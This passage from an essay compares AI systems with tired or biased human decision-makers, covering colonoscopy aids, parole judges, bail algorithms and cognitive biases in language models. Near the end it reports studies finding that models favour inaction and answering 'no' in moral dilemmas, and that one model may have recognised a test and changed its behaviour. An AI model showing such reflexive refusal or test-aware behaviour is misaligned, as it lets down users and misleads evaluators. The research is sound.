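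Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite that result as a reason to keep detection high. They reanalysed two randomised trials of AI aids at a hospital in Wuhan, comparing examinations from the early and late parts of each half-day. The detection rate fell from 13.7% early to 5.7% late without AI, but only from 23.0% to 22.1% with it.

The AI group, however, included two kinds of aid, used separately or together. One marks suspected polyps on the screen, and the other monitors how fast the doctor withdraws the camera and warns when the camera slips past a stretch of bowel. With the polyp marker alone, detection still fell from 25.3% in early examinations to 14.7% in late ones. The drop was not statistically significant, but only 102 of these examinations were late ones, so the statistical test could easily have missed a real fall. With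 the withdrawal monitor alone, detection held steady at about 20%, and with both aids it rose from 27.8% to 35.4%.

These results suggest that late in a session, the doctors missed polyps mainly because they did not bring them into view, rather than because they overlooked them on the screen. AI that marks polyps cannot help with those the camera does not show. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since withdrawal was on average only 24 seconds shorter in late sessions than in early ones.

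The trials also did not assign patients at random to a time of day. Early patients were slightly older, and more of them had come for routine screening. Lu and colleagues adjusted for these differences. However, the late figure without AI rests on just 15 examinations that found an adenoma, and two more recent studies did not find the same decline.

Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues studied 795 patients at four Danish centres that alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without (*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, 2025). Huang, Michal and colleagues analysed 1,700 examinations in Montreal by where each fell in the doctor's daily list (*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, 2026).

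| Study | How it divides the day | Without AI, earlier | Without AI, later | With AI, earlier | With AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, Wuhan | Early or late in each half-day | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Lagström and colleagues, Denmark | Before or after noon | 46.7% | 46.3% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, Montreal | First three examinations or later ones | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

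The Danish doctors showed no afternoon decline for AI to correct. But splitting the day at noon is a crude way to measure fatigue, because a doctor working at two o'clock may have started at eight or just arrived. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* notes that studies disagree about the effect of time of day, and that doctors' shift patterns may explain why. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which doctors who worked the full day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning examinations and 21.0% of afternoon ones.

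How far a doctor is through the day's list of patients is probably a better measure of tiredness than the time of day. In Montreal, unaided detection did not fall as the list went on, but aided detection fell by ten points, until the AI gave no benefit. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to prompts after hours of them. Their cohort study is a conference abstract and does not report how often doctors ignored alerts, so this explanation is still a guess. If it is right, an AI aid can become less useful as its user tires, even if the AI itself performs as well as before.

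The evidence that AI helps doctors find more adenomas overall is much stronger than the evidence that it makes up for fatigue. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients, in which AI raised the detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%. Most of the additional adenomas were tiny. Lagström and colleagues likewise counted 413 adenomas of 5 mm or less with AI and 323 without it. For adenomas of 10 mm or more, which are more likely to become cancers, the counts were 63 with AI and 61 without it.

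Results from routine practice are less consistent. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, say that earlier real-world studies generally failed to show the benefit seen in trials. In their own study, randomly chosen American veterans' hospitals received the devices. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, the study covered more than 334,000 examinations, and detection rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that adopted AI but fell slightly at the others. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that a randomised trial among experienced doctors in German private practices found no clear difference, though the trial could have missed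 a small one.

### When the aid is switched off

Doctors who get used to an aid may search less well without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was off.

The main result, according to HMP Global Learning Network, was that the detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the doctors' exposure to AI to 22.4% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

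The doctors may have done worse because they lost skill or because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The trial of residents' hours had the same difficulty, since a change meant to help came with extra work.

Some evidence points in the other direction. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. They looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the result could easily reflect differences between those individuals. AI might also help beginners learn what to look for while making experienced doctors less watchful.

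If deskilling is real, it complicates comparisons between AI and people, because the human benchmark falls once doctors start using AI. Suppose doctors using the aid find adenomas in 30% of examinations. That is 7.6 points above their rate with the aid off (22.4%), but only 1.6 points above their rate before they ever used it (28.4%). A hospital that tested an established aid by switching it off for a month could therefore overestimate its benefit, because part of the difference may come from skill the doctors lost by using it.

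### The best available human

Ethan Mollick's "best available human" standard, proposed in his newsletter One Useful Thing in 2023, compares an AI with the best person who could actually help at a given time and place. At four in the morning, that may be an exhausted doctor, or there may be nobody. Mollick did not think the AI of the time could do health care well or safely, but he wanted experts to study where AI might meet the standard, because so many people have no access to a doctor.

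Comparing a program with a tired doctor works well for a decision about a single shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rested radiologist misses 20% of a certain kind of fracture, an exhausted one misses 50%, and a program misses 40%. If only the exhausted radiologist is on duty, the rested one's rate is irrelevant, and the program is the better reader.

"Nobody" often means "somebody later". If a rested radiologist will read the scan at eight o'clock, and the injury can safely wait until then, the program should still be compared with the 20%. The standard is much easier to meet in a clinic that no radiologist ever visits.

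Over a longer period the standard has a serious flaw, because the hospital decides who is available. If managers cut the night staff, the remaining doctors get more tired and miss more, so the program passes the test more easily without having improved. A hospital should not be able to justify weak software by the exhaustion its own rota causes, just as negligence law does not let a drunk driver benefit from being drunk.

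The Wuhan study shows how naturally this reasoning arises. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple schedule changes removed the decline in detection: three-hour shifts, 45 minutes for each colonoscopy, or no more than six patients in four hours. They say such schedules do not suit many hospitals with heavy workloads, and propose AI instead. Their proposal takes the workload as given, though it may be right for a hospital that cannot hire anyone.

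The trial in children's intensive care shows only the danger of shortening shifts while each doctor's workload grows. In Boston, where a fourth intern kept the workload level, errors fell with shorter shifts. So although a hospital can only compare the program with the people on duty tonight, in planning next year's budget it should compare the program with the best use of the same money, which might be another doctor.

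### What both of them miss

A hospital can also keep the doctor and add the AI as a second reader. The important measure is then how often both miss the same case. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should measure this instead of the AI's accuracy alone. Radpour was responding to researchers who had judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that a tool that catches two hazards in three is useless only if the person using it catches none.

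Suppose a doctor misses 20% of the patients who have a disease and an AI misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of these patients. So even an AI that misses twice as many cases as the doctor could catch more than half of the ones the doctor misses.

Some cases are hard for everyone, however, so the misses will probably overlap more than this. If *ρ* is the correlation between the doctor's misses and the AI's, the formula becomes

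share missed by both = h × a + ρ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two kinds of miss, and *ρ* sets how much of that product to add. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both miss is 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 14%. The AI then catches only 6 of the doctor's 20 misses per 100 patients, instead of the 12 it would catch with no correlation.

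Radpour's example of a tired person on a night shift misses 50%. The table applies that rate to the same AI.

| | Doctor alone | With AI, independent misses | With AI, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested doctor | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Tired doctor | 50% | 20% | 27% |

The AI helps the tired doctor far more than the rested one, preventing about 23 misses per 100 patients when the correlation between the doctor's misses and the AI's is 0.3. But the tired doctor with AI still misses more than the rested doctor without it. The two miss the same number only if the AI's misses are independent of the doctor's. On these numbers, letting the doctor sleep would prevent more misses than buying the software, and doing both would prevent the most.

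That conclusion depends on how much tiredness raises the doctor's miss rate. The 50% figure is an illustration, and the Boston interns made only 36% more serious errors on the long schedule. If tiredness raised the doctor's miss rate by the same proportion, from 20% to about 27%, the tired doctor with AI would miss about 17%, fewer than the rested doctor alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the tired doctor with AI would miss more than the rested doctor alone only if tiredness raised the doctor's own miss rate above about 33%.

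Tiredness can also raise the correlation between the doctor's misses and the AI's. In colonoscopy, the AI analyses only what the doctor's camera shows. Suppose a tired doctor hurries and never brings 20% of adenomas into view. Of those on the screen, the doctor misses 30% and the AI 20%, independently. Overall, the doctor misses 44% of adenomas, the AI misses 36%, and both miss 24.8%, compared with 15.8% if their overall misses were independent. The correlation is about 0.38, even though neither influenced the other's judgement.

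All these figures optimistically assume that every disagreement ends with the right answer. For the rested doctor and a correlation of 0.3, the AI catches what the doctor has missed in about 6% of patients with the disease. If the doctor accepts only 70% of those alerts, the pair misses 15.7% instead of 13.9%. In another 26% of patients with the disease, the doctor is right and the AI has missed it. If the doctor also drops about a sixth of those correct findings because the AI didn't flag them, the pair does no better than the doctor alone.

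The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Radpour treats them as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard, but in medicine they can lead to unnecessary procedures. In the meta-analysis of 28 trials, doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. Lagström and colleagues found no significant rise in the share of patients who had only non-cancerous, non-adenomatous tissue removed. False alarms may also make doctors slower to trust the next alert, and doctors have the least patience for them when tired at the end of a long list.

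## Judges before lunch and the bail algorithm

The most quoted example of tired people making bad decisions comes from the courts. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. The study has 1,012 citations in Scopus. Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that writers on AI and law often cite these "hungry judges" in response to worries about biased algorithms. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for instance, replied that people are biased too, and that judges are much harsher just before lunch.

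The fall in favourable rulings is probably real, but later work suggests that tiredness causes much less of it than the headline figures imply. Stronger evidence shows that judges are inconsistent even when they are not impaired. Neither finding is a complete argument for using an algorithm.

### Fifty days of parole hearings

The data cover 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker and heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Most prisoners were asking for parole, and the rest for some other change, such as the removal of a tracking device. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell steadily within each session and jumped back to about 65% after each break. All eight judges were more generous at the start of a session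 than at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that the cause is mental depletion, in which making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would take the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings took more work, averaging 7.4 minutes and 90 words of written explanation, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. But the researchers did not measure the judges' mental state and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

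Hunger explains the researchers' data rather poorly. It should grow with the time since the last meal, but when they analyzed the minutes elapsed and the number of cases decided together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is weak evidence, because the two are closely correlated. The rulings before lunch were also less harsh than they sound, because almost half of the "rejections" were postponements, typically for about a month.

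### Who goes last

The depletion explanation requires that cases at the end of a session are no weaker than those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) doubted this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They gathered 227 further decisions from 12 hearing days, interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and others involved, and concluded that boards try to finish all cases from one prison before taking a break and usually hear prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners win parole less often, so the success rate would fall towards the break even if the judge never tired.

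In their *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) said that the fall persisted when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not say whether it became smaller.

Newer data suggest that lawyers explain only a little of the gap in parole rates between early and later cases. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) examines another set of rulings from the same setting. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole than similar prisoners without one, and the first three cases in a session were 17 points more likely than later ones to involve a lawyer. Lawyers would therefore account for a gap of about 3 points (0.17 × 18).

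### Stopping before a long case

Glöckner showed that a judge who never gets tired or hungry could produce a similar pattern just by planning her breaks. If she wants to stop after about an hour, she glances at the next file, guesses how long it will take, and leaves it until after the break if it would overrun. Favourable rulings take longer, so she tends to put those off.

He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling, with average durations taken from the original study. When five minutes remain, the judge has time for only 12% of the favourable cases but 46% of the others. The share of favourable rulings among the cases she can still hear is therefore

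(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

instead of 36%. The cases she puts off come first after the break, which raises the rate there to about 45%.

This explanation requires the judge to know something about the next case, if only the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say the judge knew nothing about it until the prisoner came in. When Glöckner removed all foresight from the simulation, the pattern disappeared. It reappeared, with a fall of roughly 15 points, when he made neighbouring rulings slightly alike and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. If a judge stops once she has run over time, the last case is more often a long, favourable one, so dropping last cases removes too many favourable rulings.

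Glöckner estimates that planning accounts for 15 to 45 of the roughly 60 percentage points in the original fall. Planning does not easily explain why prisoners did so well at the start of the day, since a judge is unlikely to carry a case over from the day before.

He also objects that the fall is too large for depletion to explain. Its effect size is 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. When 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect size of 0.04. In *Impossibly hungry judges*, a blog post that Nautilus also carried, Lakens (2017) says psychologists should dismiss the finding as impossible. If hunger affected people this strongly, he writes, society would "fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45." The size of the fall is a good reason to doubt that depletion caused all of it, but does not rule out a modest effect of tiredness combined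 with the effects of planning and case order.

### New data from the same boards

Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The approval rate fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30%, half the drop in the original study. After adjustment for the prisoner's record and other factors, each place further back in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Meier and colleagues say the original drop may have been larger partly because that analysis left out the last cases of each session, which Glöckner had criticised.

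The researchers also tested his explanation that judges put off long cases until after the break. That would have made hearings longer at the start of a session, but they were not. The fall shrank but did not vanish when the researchers excluded the first three or the last three cases of each session. It appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers.

These checks make it less likely that planning explains the whole pattern, but they don't settle whether the order of cases was random. The 2011 study says the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers could disrupt it.

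The paper's main result gives another reason for doubt. For each place further back in the queue, prisoners were about one percentage point more likely to return to prison later. Meier and colleagues attribute this to the longer time these prisoners served. They estimate that parole made prisoners who got it only because of their place in the queue 64 points less likely to return. That is hard to believe when only 42% of all prisoners returned, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a reduction of about 13 points.

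The later prisoners may have been riskier in ways that the files do not record, which would have given the judges good reason to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole fall in parole. They are therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but they may well explain part.

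### Tired judges elsewhere

Evidence from other courts is no firmer. Cho, Barnes and Guanara reported in 2017 that American federal judges gave longer sentences on the Monday after the clocks go forward, when people have slept less. The legal scholar Holger Spamann reanalysed the data with better methods and found no significant effect. In later years, sentences on those Mondays were slightly shorter than usual. Meier and colleagues also cite a study in which asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants earlier in the day, the reverse of the parole board pattern.

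*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews many experiments and field studies in which factors outside the law affected judges' rulings. But the evidence that tiredness is an important factor is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that it slows drivers' reactions.

When hungry judges serve as the benchmark for an AI system, an exaggerated estimate of their impairment can make a mediocre system look good. A program whose approval rate varies by 20 points depending on something irrelevant, such as how a clerk words the file, would look three times as steady as a judge whose approval rate falls by 60 points before lunch. It would look only somewhat steadier next to the 30-point fall in the newer data. If planning explains 45 of the original 60 points, tiredness causes at most 15, and the program is more arbitrary than the judge.

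As with tired doctors, there may also be a simpler remedy than software. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges.

### Noise between judges

A stronger case against human judges is how much they differ from one another when they are rested. Kahneman, who edited the parole study for its journal, later wrote *Noise* (2021) with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. It includes variation between judges and variation within one judge from day to day. Tiredness would contribute to the second kind.

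The book describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and chose a sentence for each. The average sentence was 7.0 years. Sentences from two randomly chosen judges for the same case differed by 3.8 years on average.

The standard deviation of the sentences for a given case was about 3.4 years. Part of this came from some judges being harsher than others across the board, which had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The rest, also 2.4 years, came from judges reacting differently to particular cases, so that a generally lenient judge might still be severe on fraud. The two parts add up as squares:

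3.4² ≈ 2.4² + 2.4²

Each judge saw each case only once, so the study could not measure how much a judge's decisions would vary from day to day. Any effect of mood or tiredness is included in the second 2.4-year component. Even if tiredness accounted for all of that component, which is very unlikely, rest would only reduce the standard deviation from 3.4 years to 2.4. Judges may also behave differently with a real defendant in front of them.

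The study also predates the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987 and set a recommended range for each combination of offence and criminal record. The guidelines were meant to make judges more consistent without replacing them.

### The bail algorithm

The best-known study comparing judges with an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied decisions about whether to release defendants before trial, using records of 758,027 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so there was a single outcome to predict.

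The study used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small sets of yes-or-no rules, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any earlier failures to appear. The researchers trained the program on defendants whom judges had released and tested it on others outside the training data. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

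A fair test has to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. The judge may have noticed something that is not in the records, such as whether a supportive family was in the courtroom. An algorithm that would release this defendant might look right only because nobody can check.

Kleinberg and colleagues took advantage of the fact that some judges release more people than others, although the defendants they see are similar because courts assign cases to them more or less by chance. Here is how the method works, with made-up figures:

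1. Out of every 100 defendants, lenient judges release 90, and 14 of those miss court.
2. Strict judges release 80 out of 100, and 11 of those miss court.
3. The algorithm takes the 90 whom the lenient judges released and jails the 10 it considers riskiest. If 5 of those 10 were among the people who missed court, 9 of the remaining 80 did.

The algorithm has now jailed as many people as the strict judges, but with 9 missed court dates instead of 11. The researchers know whether each of the 80 people missed court because the lenient judges had released them all.

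This method can test only whether the algorithm chooses well when it jails additional people. To estimate what would happen if it released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They then checked how much the results changed if the jailed people were riskier. On this basis, the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The researchers also found that it could make such gains while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed.

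The judges seem to do worse partly because they are inconsistent. When the researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges, its decisions led to better outcomes than the judges' own. The model followed what judges typically do with a given kind of defendant and left out individual judges' departures from that pattern. If those departures had mostly reflected useful information from the courtroom, removing them should have made the decisions worse.

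The figures come from a simulation on old cases, and they depend on what courts want from a bail decision. If a judge releases a risky 19-year-old, the algorithm counts it as a mistake, whether the judge misjudged the risk or understood it and thought jail too harsh for someone so young.

### What consistency leaves behind

An algorithm that always gives the same answer to the same case has no noise, but its answers can still be wrong. Statisticians measure this with the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the decisions and the right answer. For cases with the same right answer, it splits exactly into two parts:

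mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here "bias" is the average error, whatever its cause, and need not be a cognitive bias. Noise is the standard deviation of the decisions.

Suppose the right sentence for a certain kind of case is 24 months. Judges give 26 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and an algorithm gives every defendant 29 months.

| Who decides | Bias (months) | Noise (months) | Mean squared error |
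|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2 | 6 | 4 + 36 = 40 |
| Average of three judges | 2 | 3.5 | 4 + 12 = 16 |
| Algorithm | 5 | 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 |

By squared error, the algorithm is clearly better than a single judge. But it gives every defendant five months too many. Over 1,000 defendants that is 5,000 excess months in prison, compared with a net 2,000 under the judges. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, only about 31% of defendants would get 29 months or more from a judge. The algorithm scores better because squared error penalises large mistakes heavily and the algorithm avoids the rare sentence of 40 months. Someone who cares more about the total time people wrongly spend in prison would prefer the judges.

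Three judges who decide independently and average their sentences do better than the algorithm on both counts, because averaging cancels much of their noise. Running the algorithm three times would change nothing. So even a lot of noise among judges does not by itself justify using an algorithm, and it may be better to compare the algorithm with a panel first. However, a court with thousands of bail hearings may not be able to afford panels.

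The algorithm's error is easier to correct than the errors of hundreds of judges. If someone discovers that the algorithm adds five months to every sentence, the developers can subtract them in every court at once. But someone has to discover the error first, which is difficult in bail decisions. If a tool overestimates the risk of some group, it will keep members of that group in jail, and nobody will see how they would have behaved if released.

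Errors can also differ between groups. *Access to Justice via Parole* examined 2,361 Israeli parole cases and found lower odds of parole for the minority group after accounting for other factors. Danziger and colleagues had found no significant effect of ethnicity in their sample. If the disparity is unfair, a program trained to imitate these boards could reproduce it while removing all variation between judges and between morning and afternoon.

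### Risk scores in the courtroom

In practice, courts usually give a risk score to a judge, who can ignore it. Megan Stevenson and Doleac, the economist who had cited hungry judges, studied Virginia's use of such scores in sentencing. Sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges remained lenient toward young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending but whom courts traditionally consider less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have mistaken this kind of deliberate leniency for prediction errors.

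In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many American courts use before trial. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the score or a large language model without the judge would have made them less accurate. The assessment adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record, so a more detailed model like the one in New York might do better. But that model's advantage over judges would also have to hold in a courtroom, where the judge can see things that the records leave out.

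## Cognitive biases in people and in language models

People have cognitive biases even when they are rested and sober, so the unimpaired benchmark includes them too. Psychologists have measured these biases since the 1970s, and in recent years researchers have given many of the same problems to language models. The models share some human biases, lack or reverse others, and have at least one that people hardly show. When a person and a model share a bias, the person's errors help predict the model's, but the bias also makes the model's errors harder for that person to notice.

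### Linda, a disease and a vaccine

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true is

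P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since P(B given A) cannot exceed 1, the product cannot exceed P(A). If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and 90% of bank tellers like her are feminists, the chance of both is 4.5%. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought that people were judging how closely Linda resembled each description instead of how probable it was.

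In their 1981 framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the first group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option when it was worded as "400 people will die".

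Omission bias is the tendency to judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about a vaccine that would prevent a deadly illness but could itself kill a few children. Many were reluctant to use it even when it would cause fewer deaths than the illness.

### Whether the answers are irrational

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy arises largely from how the question is worded. In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and "feminist bank teller" is a more plausible description of someone like Linda than "bank teller". He also pointed out that, on one standard view, probabilities describe how often things happen, so they don't apply to a single woman. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, most people avoid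 the fallacy. In a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler, this change in wording reduced errors from 91% to 22%.

Counting helps with other problems too. Suppose 1% of women have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Many people think that a woman who tests positive probably has the disease. The same facts are easier to use as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, while 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive. Only 8 of the 103 women with a positive result, or about 8%, have the disease. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people often neglect base rates, such as the 1% here, when they read probabilities but improve when they read frequencies.

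Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already discovered the benefit of counting. In a question about heart attacks in their 1983 paper, counting cut conjunction errors from 65% to 25%. They took this to mean that people know the rule but often fail to apply it without a prompt. They had also asked people which statement about Linda they would rather bet on. A bet pays only if the statement is true, so plausibility shouldn't matter, yet 56% bet on the feminist bank teller.

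So the wording explains part of the 85%, and a real mistake explains much of the rest. The human error rate on what is logically one problem runs from about 20% to about 90%, which makes comparisons with AI harder. A model that makes the error half the time could be better or worse than people, depending on how the researcher posed the question to them.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, say that a bias can be either an error or an adaptation to a particular context. A doctor who says that a treatment has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% mortality rate, may be hinting that it compares well with the alternatives, and it is reasonable for a patient to respond to that hint. This defence of framing effects is weaker for the problem about 600 people with a disease, because both groups of participants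 knew both options and could work out every outcome.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a broader objection in 1981, arguing that no experiment could show that people are incompetent at reasoning.

1. To call an answer irrational, a researcher needs a norm of good reasoning.
2. The only way to justify such a norm is to show that it fits ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound.
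3. The norm therefore describes the competence behind those intuitions.
4. Wrong answers in experiments must then come from something else, such as a lapse in performance, a lack of mathematical training, or a researcher who has applied the wrong norm.

Cohen's argument is weakest where it moves from considered intuitions to the ability that people actually use. Many people who choose the feminist bank teller accept the rule once somebody explains it, and then say they were wrong. Their considered intuition supports the norm and conflicts with their first answer. Even if Cohen is right about competence, people who rely on a doctor's or judge's decisions are affected by performance. A patient who gets the wrong diagnosis because the doctor neglected a base rate is no better off if the doctor was capable of getting it right.

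### Famous problems and memorised answers

In 2023, Binz and Schulz ran the first well-known tests on language models, giving GPT-3 problems from cognitive psychology. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) cites their study as evidence that models show anchoring, availability and framing effects. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they have just seen. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 test items. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that later models got better at the classic tasks.

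That improvement is hard to interpret, because the classic problems and their solutions appear in many textbooks and web pages. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a conjunction problem in its original form and in an edited form with the same logic. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Swapping the order of the options never changed its choice. Jev had most likely learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule. A tester who used only the original would have concluded that Jev was free of a bias that most students have.

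Memorised knowledge can also produce a bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120B showed practically no framing effect when the prompt did not mention framing, because it almost always chose the sure option under both wordings. The effect appeared when the prompt named it, and it was larger in an invented scenario than in the textbook one, which rules out simple recall of the published percentages. The model may have applied a general description of the effect, or it may have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. The result is only suggestive because it rests on one scenario of each kind, but it is a reason to doubt studies whose prompts name the effect being tested.

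### Doing nothing, and saying no

Moral dilemmas have no well-known right answers to memorise, but researchers can test whether responses to them are consistent. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The study used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on an employer, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

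The models were also biased toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps a lot of people. Answering "no" to both "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" is a contradiction. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers shifted by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

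Asking both ways makes it possible to separate the two biases. Let *a*₁ be the share of answers in favour of acting when the question is "Do you act?", and *a*₂ the share when it is "Do you refrain?". Then

overall support for acting = (a₁ + a₂) / 2

yes–no bias = a₂ − a₁

For example, if a model supports acting in 20% of its answers to "Do you act?" and 40% of its answers to the other question, its overall support is 30% and its yes–no bias is 20 points. A researcher who asked only "Do you act?" would underestimate the model's support for acting.

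Using one wording can also hide a difference between models and people. 404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when they only had to carry on as before. An evaluator who used only questions where altruism required action would have concluded that the models and the people behaved alike.

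In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down if the driver says so; in the second, the friend will put it down unless the driver objects. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version but ends its suffering in the second, so Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as action bias. The table adds the results expected from answering by coin flip.

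| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |

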